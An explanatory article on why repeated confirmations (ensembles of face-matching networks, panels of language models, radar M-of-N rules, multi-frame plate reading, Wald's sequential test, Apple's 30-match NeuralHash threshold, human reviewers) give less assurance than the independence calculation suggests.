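Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes thought both models too extreme, since reliable instruments also make random errors and biased ones don't always give the same result. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* they allowed for both, and the exceptions remained but covered a considerably smaller range of cases. They also criticised Bovens and Hartmann's model because a long series of identical reports from one instrument never becomes suspicious in that model, as it does with the witnesses.

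Which of these models fits an automated match depends on the likely error. A number-plate reader that misreads a character because a leaf blew past the camera behaves like the random instrument. If it reads the same seven characters in the next five frames, a leaf is no longer a plausible explanation, and a second camera would do little more to rule it out. A face program that confuses two similar men behaves like the stuck instrument. Running more pictures of the same face through the program can't correct that error, so the police need another kind of evidence.

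### Ten face matchers that must agree

An easy way to get a second match for a face is to train a second network. Pangelinan and colleagues measured how much this helps using their ten copies of the AdaFace network, which differ only in their random starting weights. They accepted a match only if all ten copies ranked the same person first, and they ignored the scores.

They tried this rule in 36 scenarios, which combined nine galleries with four levels of picture quality. Four of the galleries held between one and four photographs of each of 12,926 men, and five held two photographs each of between 2,500 and 12,500 men. The probes were clear, blurred, or shrunk to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged again. To see what each extra matcher added, the researchers also drew smaller groups at random from the ten. With one photograph per man, the results were:

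| Probe | Matchers | Non-mated searches in which all named the same stranger | Enrolled people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| Clear | 4 | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Clear | 10 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 2 | 29.1% | 11.3% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 4 | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 10 | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 2 | 24.8% | 48.1% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 4 | 7.6% | 62.8% |
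| 14 by 14 pixels | 10 | 1.9% | 72.3% |

When a clear picture showed a man who was not in the gallery, two matchers agreed on the same stranger in about 35% of searches. If they had picked strangers at random, they would have agreed in one of every 12,926 searches. If each of the other nine matchers independently had a 35% chance of naming the first one's choice, all ten would agree in about one of every 12,700 searches (0.35⁹). All ten actually agreed in 5.7% of searches, about 700 times as often.

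The table also shows where independence breaks down. Going from two matchers to four removes more than half of the wrong agreements. After that, each additional matcher joins the others on the same stranger about 86% of the time. The easy errors have gone, and most of the remaining searches are ones in which some man in the gallery really does resemble the man in the probe, at least to a network with this training. (The paper at one point attributes the wrong acceptances on clear pictures to matchers that disagree. It must mean the reverse, because the rule rejects a search whenever they disagree.)

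Agreement among all ten has a likelihood ratio of about 99.9 ÷ 5.7, or 18, on clear pictures. One matcher with a good threshold does far better, as the comparison with the two kinds of threshold shows. The fixed threshold is 0.495, which suits clear probes. The researchers reset the ideal one for every scenario so that the two error rates were as nearly equal as possible. These results are again for one photograph per man:

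| Probe | Rule | Enrolled people missed | Non-mated searches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ten matchers agree | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Clear | Ideal threshold | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Clear | Fixed threshold | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Ten matchers agree | 21.9% | 3.6% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Ideal threshold | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Fixed threshold | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Ten matchers agree | 72.3% | 1.9% |
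| 14 by 14 pixels | Ideal threshold | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The ideal threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, almost entirely because of picture quality. The agreement rule's main advantage is that it needs no threshold. In the 27 scenarios with degraded probes, it had the best or joint-best accuracy in 25, and its accuracy was always within 1.3 percentage points of the ideal threshold's.

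Accuracy here means the average of the success rates in mated and non-mated searches, so it gives both kinds of error equal weight. On the poorest pictures, the agreement rule is about as accurate as the ideal threshold, but with a very different mix of errors. It rarely accepts someone who isn't enrolled, but it misses 54 to 72% of enrolled people, depending on the gallery. Accuracy on these pictures was highest with three or four matchers. Adding more prevented further wrong matches but rejected even more correct ones.

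Pangelinan and colleagues stress that when all ten matchers agree, they name the right man 97 to 100% of the time, but that figure covers only mated searches. An investigator who doesn't know whether the man is enrolled also needs to count the non-mated searches. Suppose that one probe in ten shows an enrolled man, and the police run 1,000 searches with pictures of the poorest quality. In the 100 mated searches, the ten matchers agree 28 times and are right 27 times. In the 900 non-mated searches, they agree on a stranger 17 times. An accepted match is right in 27 of 45 cases, or 60%. For the other galleries, the figure is between 60 and 70%.

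On clear pictures, agreement between the matchers is less reliable than the ideal score threshold. Agreement would accept all 100 enrolled men and 51 strangers, so 66% of accepted matches would be right, against 96% with the threshold. On the poorest pictures the threshold does much worse than agreement. It would accept about 340 strangers, and no more than 13% of its matches would be right. Because each rule is stronger where the other is weaker, requiring both might work better than either alone.

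With clear probes, all ten matchers surprisingly agreed on the same stranger less often when the gallery was larger. They did so in 8.3% of searches of 2,500 men and 6.1% of searches of 12,500, perhaps because a larger gallery gives them more strangers to choose from. The trend may reverse in much larger galleries, which are more likely to contain someone who looks almost the same as the person in the probe. NIST's large tests used a gallery with about a thousand times as many people as the largest one here.

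The ten matchers were also about as similar as separate networks can be. Matchers with different designs and training pictures might disagree more often about strangers, which would make their agreement stronger evidence, but the researchers did not test this. They also degraded each picture in only one way and used only photographs of Black men. Real surveillance pictures often combine blur with an odd angle and a half-hidden face, and because all the matchers would receive the same picture, they could make the same mistake.

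### Asking an AI model again

Someone who doubts an AI assistant's answer can ask again. Answers vary because the model usually picks its words partly at random, so a repeated answer looks more trustworthy. But a model can also make the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a *self-consistent error* and tests for it by drawing 15 more answers to the same question. If all 15 mean the same as the original wrong answer, asking again can't expose the mistake.

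*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from several. It measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same questions. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of one family, and 0.47 for models from different companies. Asking a different model therefore gives more information than asking the same one again, but the errors of models from different companies are still far from independent.

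Suppose that four models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the questions. In Liu's model, a correlation of 0.5 makes the second wrong 60% of the time when the first is, the third 73% of the time when both of those are, and the fourth 80% of the time when all three are:

chance that all four are wrong = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × 0.8 = 7%

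Even when all four models are wrong, which has a 7% chance of happening, they mislead the user only if they agree on the same wrong answer. If each model that errs picks the most likely wrong answer with probability s, the chance that all four agree on it is 7% × s⁴, or 0.4% for s = 0.5. If the question is whether two photographs show the same person, there is only one possible wrong answer, so s is 1 and the chance stays at 7%. Asking each model which of many people a photograph shows is safer, provided that no single look-alike is likely to fool them all.

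Liu calls this remaining error the *shared-error floor*, because no voting rule can detect a mistake on which all the models agree. This error varied with the subject. On a test of competition mathematics, where each problem has many possible wrong answers, four models agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, unanimous panels were right only 76.9% of the time. The shared mistakes often came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

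The science figure may exaggerate the problem. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25% and the models' developers report far higher scores. Some of the shared errors may have come from the set-up, for example from answers being cut off too early.

Sampling one model many times does not make up for the lack of a second model. On 30 math competition problems, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while the most common of four answers from four models was right 70% of the time. Some of that gap could reflect stronger models in the group of four, but groups of different models still scored 12 to 17 percentage points higher when Liu matched the models for accuracy. On 30 problems, that is a difference of only four or five answers.

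### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

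Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A user who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer errors, but the second model will catch a smaller share of them.

The same problem arises when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company mark the other models' answers, then compared the marks with the correct answers. Each marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. The overrating was largest for models from its own company.

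A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. Liu also warns that a vote may not beat the best member of an uneven panel. But a user without the answers may not know which model is best, and a vote at least avoids relying on the worst.

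Panels that judge whether a statement is true have the same weakness. In *JuryProbe* (2026), panels of AI judges looked for errors planted in factual claims, with no reference works to consult. In one of the paper's two main sets of claims, the judges unanimously missed an error about 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. In the other set, they did so about 18 times as often. *JuryProbe* uses such results to decide when a panel's verdict needs checking against trusted sources.

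When answers are numbers, the correlation shows how many independent opinions a group is worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ, the average forecast is as accurate as that of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

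Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. People who check a machine's match may be less independent than that, since they may see its answer before forming their own.

All of these tests used written questions, so they don't measure how often AI assistants would misidentify the same face or number plate. Averages can also hide large differences between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asked pairs of models the same science questions five times each and compared their answers. Among pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5% to 2.1% across four example pairs of models.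 Part of that spread comes from how often each model errs and how plausible the wrong options are. An operator can still measure this overlap before choosing a second checker for identifications, by collecting the first system's known false matches and counting how many the second system accepts.

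## How do systems build repeated confirmation in?

Designers can build repeated checks into a system so that it reports an identification only after enough of them agree. They then have to decide how many checks to require. The usual calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but they often don't.

### Counting radar detections

A radar scans the sky every few seconds and picks up echoes from aircraft, but also false alarms from noise and rain. Software called a tracker links echoes from successive scans into paths, or *tracks*. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic* explains that a new track is tentative until there is enough evidence for the tracker to confirm it. The simplest test is the *M-of-N rule*, which confirms a track after at least M detections in N scans.

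If each scan independently gives a detection with probability p, the chance of confirmation is a sum over every number of detections k from M to N:

chance of confirmation = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans out of N. Suppose an empty patch of sky gives a false alarm in 1% of scans, and the radar detects a real aircraft in 90% of them. If the rule is three of five, the chance of confirming an aircraft that isn't there is:

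10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ = 0.00000985

That is about 1 in 100,000. Putting 0.9 in place of 0.01 gives the chance of confirming a real aircraft, which is 99.1%. The other rules for five scans compare as follows:

| Detections required in five scans | Real aircraft confirmed | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
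| 4 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring an echo in three of five scans finds more of the aircraft than relying on a single scan and makes about a thousand times fewer false confirmations, though it takes longer. Requiring all five would lose 41% of the aircraft, because a single missed echo would reject a track.

The 1 in 100,000 figure applies to one patch of sky. A radar watching 100,000 patches would confirm about one false track every five scans, for the same reason that a large gallery produces more false matches.

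Aircraft and cars also move between scans, so the tracker has to accept any echo in an area around the predicted position. In a car radar example in MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic*, that area grows from 1 cell of the radar's grid to 51, 124 and then 225 as the tracker predicts further ahead. A false alarm in any of those cells can keep a false track alive, and MathWorks warns that the simple sum is too optimistic in such conditions. Stricter rules also require the radar to detect targets more reliably. To confirm 90% of real targets after a first detection in this example, the radar has to detect a target in 55% of scans under a two-of-four rule, 81% under three of four, and 97% under four of four.

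A wind turbine throws the calculation off even more, because it can return an echo on every scan. Suppose that one patch in a thousand contains such an object and the overall false alarm rate is still 1%. These objects cause only a tenth of the false alarms, but the three-of-five rule now produces a false confirmation in about 1 in 1,000 patches, a hundred times the calculated rate. Requiring five of five doesn't help, since the turbine can return an echo on all five scans.

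### Combining video frames

Cameras take many pictures a second, so reporting a match whenever any single frame produces one is a bad rule. If a detector gives a false alarm in 1% of frames, and frames are independent, a harmless clip of 300 frames has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a surveillance system that waits for several frames before it raises most kinds of alarm. Dumitru and Spînu tested its fire and smoke detector on 49 clips. When any single frame could raise the alarm, the detector found all 24 fires but also raised it in 13 of the 25 harmless clips. When a detection had to last for several consecutive frames, the system found 23 fires and gave one false alarm. The second version also discarded detections of an implausible size or colour,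 so the improvement can't be attributed to repetition alone. With only 25 harmless clips, the second version's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

Number-plate readers usually combine readings from several frames by majority vote. In *A Robust Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition Based on the YOLO Detector* (2018), the program collects the readings from every frame of one vehicle and picks the most common character at each position. If the plate is BXK 4827 and three frames give 8XK 4827, BXK 4B27 and BXK 4821, each reading has one wrong character, but the vote still produces the correct plate.

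If the program reads each character correctly in 90% of frames, it gets all seven characters right in only 48% of single frames. Taking the majority reading for each character across five independent frames would get each one right 99.1% of the time, by the same three-of-five calculation as before, and the whole plate right 94% of the time.

Dumitru and Spînu's program takes a vote among readings from different frames, counting only those that fit the format of a Romanian plate and giving more weight to confident ones. In 33 clips, reading the best single frame gave 22 correct plates, and the full system gave 27. It failed on plates it misread in almost every frame, for example by reading a 5 as an S. Dumitru and Spînu concede that no way of combining frames can fix those errors.

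The system probably returned no plate in those six clips. Its average character error rate was 0.182, which over 33 clips adds up to 6.0, the same total that 27 perfect readings and six blanks would give. The format check would explain the blanks, because it rejects an S where a Romanian plate has a digit. A blank is much safer than a wrong plate. But the check can't catch a 3 misread as an 8, since both are digits.

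Many errors can remain after combining frames. In a larger test, described in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*, Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) gave 99 teams five consecutive blurred pictures of each of 3,000 vehicles. The winners misread 17.87% of the plates, and the average team misread 38.7%.

The winning program added up the raw scores (logits) that each possible character received in the five frames, rather than counting votes, and chose the character with the highest total. Suppose four frames slightly favour B over 8, at 55%, while one clear frame gives 99% to the 8. A vote would choose B, but the added scores give about 98% to the 8. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the odds from each frame, which is correct only if the frames are independent. If something affects all five, such as a bent plate, the program counts the same evidence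 five times and its confidence is too high.

The contest results show little difference in confidence between right and wrong readings. The winners' average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher for correct readings than for wrong ones, and the third-placed team's was 2.38 points higher. The seventeenth-placed team, which read 77.3% of plates correctly, had a gap of 22.8 points. Laroca and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign of better calibration, but it is a weak sign because a team can widen the gap by rescaling its scores.

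Face systems can average the vectors from several frames before they search the gallery, which reduces the effect of a blink or a blurred frame. They can instead keep the highest score from any frame, but that gives a stranger more chances to match. Either way, neighbouring frames share most of their faults. At 25 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 56 centimetres between frames, and any dirt on the lens stays in the same place. If the errors in 25 frames have a correlation of 0.9, the frames are equivalent to about 1.1 independent frames, by the formula given earlier for forecasters.

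Dumitru and Spînu's face module shows how a second check can add nothing at all. It accepts a face only if the distance between the two vectors is below 1.0 and their cosine similarity is above 0.4. But both figures come from the same two vectors:

similarity = 1 − distance² / 2

Any distance below 1.0 therefore means a similarity above 0.5, so the second threshold cannot reject a face that passed the first. The module rejected all 4,069 strangers in a test with 96 people enrolled, but all of those rejections came from the first threshold.

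### Wald's sequential test

The M-of-N rule gives every detection the same weight, whether it is clear or faint, and somebody has to choose N in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that avoids both limitations. After each look, the user multiplies the likelihood ratios obtained so far and compares the product with two bounds:

upper bound = (1 − β) / α

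lower bound = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of accepting a wrong identification, and β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a right one. The user accepts the identification if the product reaches the upper bound, rejects it if the product falls to the lower bound, and makes another observation if the product is between the two.

If α is 0.1% and β is 5%, the upper bound is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950 and the lower bound is about 0.05. Three independent looks with a ratio of 10 each bring the product to 10, then 100, then 1,000, which is above the upper bound, so the system accepts the identification. One excellent picture with a ratio of 1,000 would also be enough.

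The upper bound limits the chance of accepting a wrong identification, however many looks the user takes. Any series of looks that ends with a ratio of 950 or more is at least 950 times as probable if the identification is right as if it is wrong. The probabilities of all such series can't add up to more than 1 if the identification is right, so they can't add up to more than 1 ÷ 950, or about 0.1%, if it is wrong. According to *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of teaching notes, the ratio for a wrong identification has at most a 0.1% chance of ever exceeding 1,000. By contrast, someone who keeps searching until a single match turns up will eventually get one for almost anybody.

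To see how many looks the test saves, suppose that each look matches the right person 90% of the time and a stranger 9% of the time. A match then has a ratio of 10 and a failure to match has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.91, or 0.11, so a failure roughly cancels one match. With the same bounds, three matches in a row lead to acceptance and two failures in a row to rejection. The smallest fixed number of looks that meets both error targets is six, with at least four matches required:

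| | Four matches in six looks | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | 0.085% | 0.096% |
| Right people rejected | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Average looks for the right person | 6 | 3.7 |
| Average looks for a stranger | 6 | 2.4 |

A system using the four-of-six rule could also stop as soon as the result is certain, which would cut its averages to 4.4 and 3.3 looks. It would still need more looks than the sequential test.

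Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs no more looks on average than any other test whose two error rates are no higher, whether the identification is right or wrong. Lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), call this unexpectedly strong, because one might expect a test that is slower for the right person to be faster for strangers. In many cases, the test needs at least 50% fewer looks than a test with a fixed number, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. The proof concerns averages, so a difficult case can still take much longer.

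Wald's α isn't the probability that an accepted match is wrong. In the stolen coat case, there were 1,001 possible thieves, so the prior odds against each were 1,000 to 1. A product of 1,000 passes the upper bound of 950 but only brings the odds to even. To be 99% sure, the police would need a product of 99,000.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the bounds remain valid for looks that share a cause of error, provided that each new ratio takes the earlier looks into account. Multiplying 10 by 10 by 10 for three frames of one film ignores this condition, so the bounds no longer hold. If 3% of strangers resemble the person sought closely enough to match in every frame, the test will accept at least 3% of strangers, thirty times the 0.1% target.

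*Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) describes a neural network that estimates the combined ratio for video while allowing for the correlation between frames. In tests on three video collections, it was more accurate than the other classifiers and needed fewer frames. The network learns these correlations from videos with known answers, so it may not allow for a cause of error that those videos didn't contain.

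Radar trackers can use the same idea in place of the M-of-N rule. They keep a running score for each track, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which rises with each detection and falls with each miss.

### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among photographs people upload to iCloud, its storage service. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the safeguards. The phone would run NeuralHash on each photograph and compare the resulting hash with those of known images. Encryption would hide the outcome of these comparisons from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's servers could then open low-resolution copies of the matching photographs and check them with a second, independent hash. If that confirmed the matches, an employee would look at the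 copies before Apple closed the account and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US child safety organisation.

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. It assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photograph in a million. An account with 100,000 innocent photographs then has 0.1 false matches on average, and the M-of-N sum gives the chance of reaching each number:

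| False matches in 100,000 photographs | Chance, if independent |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% |
| At least 2 | 0.47% |
| At least 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| At least 7 | 1 in 55 billion |
| At least 8 | 1 in 4.4 trillion |

Eight matches would therefore have met the target for such an account, and an account with a million photographs would have needed 15. Apple says it arrived at 30 by assuming a library larger than any that existed. *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, notes that the size of this library can be calculated from the other figures, which gives about 5.8 million photographs. For most users, 30 was far more than the calculation required. Because of this higher threshold, an account with 20 known abuse images would never have come to Apple's attention.

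Apple measured its error rate on 100 million ordinary photographs, three of which wrongly matched. The assumed rate of one in a million is 33 times higher. Apple overstated this margin as two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but it is still large. Even allowing for the small number of errors, the true rate for such photographs is very unlikely to be above 9 in 100 million.

The second, much weaker test used about 500,000 pornographic images, which seem more likely than holiday photos to resemble the images on the list, and found no false matches. But a test of that size would find none about 5% of the time even if the error rate were six in a million, so it can't confirm the assumed rate of one in a million for this kind of picture. The threshold of 30 would still easily allow for that much uncertainty, provided the errors were independent.

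Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* criticised both tests. It called 100.5 million photographs a small sample for a service that might receive billions a day, and noted that Apple had said almost nothing about what the photographs showed. The sample size is a weaker objection than Open Privacy's suggestion that NeuralHash may falsely match some kinds of image more often than others. A threshold works well when false matches are scattered over many accounts, but one person's photographs tend to resemble each other, so false matches could be concentrated in a few accounts.

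Suppose that NeuralHash wrongly matches one in 10,000 photographs of a certain kind, and that one photograph in 10,000 is of that kind. Such photographs would have added only about one false match to Apple's test of 100 million. But someone with 100,000 of them would have ten false matches on average and a 1 in 4 million chance of reaching 30, which is 250,000 times Apple's target.

Near-identical photographs are a more extreme case because they should share a hash. If one picture in a burst of 30 matches by accident, the other 29 probably will too. An account with one such burst would have about a one in a million chance of reaching the threshold, unless the system counted repeated hashes only once. Apple's review doesn't discuss this.

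The calculation covers only accidental matches, not forged ones. An attacker could send a victim many harmless-looking pictures altered to match the list, and the victim might save them. If the same person is making all the forgeries, thirty are hardly less likely than one. Educated Guesswork considers Apple's procedure for choosing the threshold reasonable when nobody is trying to cheat, but useless against such an attack.

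Apple relied on the second hash, and then the human reviewer, to catch forgeries. The list of hashes was also secret, although anyone who had one of the images could calculate its hash. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains that the second hash works only if two pictures that share a NeuralHash are unlikely to share the second hash too. A second hash calculated from the first would look different but repeat all its errors. The second hash also had to stay secret, or a forger could make a picture that matched both. Apple's plan to run it only on its own servers would have helped keep it secret. Educated Guesswork wanted Apple to publish figures on how often the two hashes made the same mistakes, which would have been the most useful test of this safeguard.

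Apple didn't have the original images, so its reviewers would check whether the copies showed child abuse rather than whether they matched the list. A harmless picture that wrongly matched on both hashes would still look harmless to a reviewer.

Apple also planned to guard against errors in the list itself, since a wrong entry would produce wrong matches however well the hashes worked. It would use a hash only if at least two child safety organisations under different governments had supplied it. This rule protects against one organisation's mistake, but less well if organisations copy entries from each other. Educated Guesswork adds that two governments could agree to put each other's chosen images on their lists.

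Much of the opposition had little to do with error rates. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, privacy campaigners feared that authoritarian governments would use the technology to find dissidents and journalists, and Apple employees posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel, many of them complaints. Apple replied that it would refuse any government request to add other kinds of images. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, so the threshold of 30 was never used on real accounts.

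## Do human checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

Police forces and passport offices usually have a person check the software's matches before anybody acts on them. This helps only if people can tell similar strangers apart, and most people are worse at that than they think. The average person gets 20 to 30% of pairs wrong in standard tests with clear photographs of unfamiliar faces, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). But 73% of the volunteers surveyed in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) said they trusted themselves to identify a person.

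### Choosing from a list of candidates

Australian passport staff use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this job. The study used a program from Cognitec, which also made the one that searches Britain's Police National Database. The program compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and listed the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

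| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, more than either of the first two groups, but would never have caught a fraud. A separate group of students with no time limit was right on only 45% of lists for adults and 39% for children, so the time limit doesn't explain the poor results. The photographs were hard to compare because an adult's two pictures were nearly ten years apart on average.

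Practice didn't seem to help. The passport staff had been in the job for eight years on average and checked about 60 such lists a day, but their accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so a passport office could probably gain more by testing its staff and giving this work to the best of them. The specialists overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, but did better overall because they picked a stranger less often. Avoiding that mistake matters more when a wrong choice could lead to an arrest. There were only seven specialists, so the true average accuracy for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 85%.

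Comparing a photograph with a living person is also difficult. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of people who presented a photograph of somebody else.

Longer lists make the task harder. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with 100 candidates, both novices and experienced reviewers chose more wrong faces, found fewer right ones, and were slower and less confident than with shorter lists. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who hadn't found the face after a search often guessed. A police force that asks for more candidates to avoid missing the right one may therefore lose some of the benefit when a person reads the list. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit returned 243 candidates, and the examiner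 chose the ninth.

### Better software leaves harder errors

When a program improves, the strangers it still confuses with the right person tend to be the ones who look most like him. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared lists of possible matches from older and newer programs in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* According to the summary by Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, examiners using the newer lists found the right person less often when he was there and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't. The newer program may still be better overall, because it puts the right person on the list more often.

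Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured the effect with four commercial programs. They calculated every program's scores for pairs of strangers from a set of about 2,000 people and picked out high-scoring pairs at three levels. Then they showed 801 untrained reviewers nine of these pairs and three pairs that did show the same person, without revealing what the program had concluded. The middle figure below comes from the paper's measures of reviewers' sensitivity and caution:

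| Share of stranger pairs that score this high | Reviewers who thought they were one person |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds can therefore increase risk when a system relies on human review. But a stricter threshold still leaves far fewer errors in total. Suppose a program compares a million pairs of strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it reports 1,000 wrong matches, and reviewers would let about 90 through. At one in 100,000, it reports ten, and reviewers would let two or three through. The main risk is that an operator tests the reviewers on easy errors, finds that they catch more than 90%, and expects the same after tightening the threshold.

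These results also show how much a reviewer's agreement adds to a match. Reviewers accepted 67% of the true pairs and 21% of the pairs of most similar strangers, so a "same person" verdict was about 3 times as likely for a true pair. Compared with the least similar strangers, it was about 8 times as likely. If a match has even odds of being right before the review, a reviewer's agreement therefore raises the probability to about 76% when the alternative is a very similar stranger and 89% when it is one of the least similar. Trained examiners would probably do better. The true pairs were also the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold, so reviewers might accept more of the true matches they normally see.

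Reviewers caught some programs' errors more often than others'. At the strictest level, they accepted roughly 17% of the wrong matches from two programs and 29% of those from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this when choosing a program. That's sensible, but each percentage comes from just three pairs of faces, so the ranking might be different with another three.

### How the machine's answer influences people

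Checkers usually know the software's conclusion, because its match is why they are looking at the pictures. In an early experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) put labels beside pairs of faces and told participants that the labels came from a computer. The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. Participants did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when told to ignore it.

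Howard and colleagues tried to find out why. They showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a simple check with celebrities' faces. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that either a computer or another person had made the decision. For each pair, half of those volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the other, so any difference between the two halves' answers came from the label.

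| Label | True pairs accepted | Pairs of strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Howard and colleagues found that the label lowered the resemblance people required before they said "same person", much like lowering the threshold of a face recognition program. They found no clear sign that it distracted people from the faces and made them worse at telling true pairs from false ones. The likelihood ratio of a "same person" verdict falls from about 3.7 without a label to 2.9 when the volunteer has seen the machine's "same person" label, so a checker who has seen the label still adds evidence, but less than one who hasn't.

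Labels from people influenced volunteers as much as labels from computers did, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than computers' (8%). So showing checkers a colleague's identification instead of the software's doesn't remove this influence.

The algorithm's influence probably grows when the faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave their own answer. They then learned what a simulated system had decided and could change their answer. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. Its advice improved their overall accuracy at every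 viewing time, most of all at two seconds, but made them less accurate on the pairs it got wrong.

Even with this help, people were less accurate on average than the system alone, which got 72 of the 78 pairs right. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, made the system fail only on pairs that more than 89% of unaided people get right. Participants still often accepted these errors and overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

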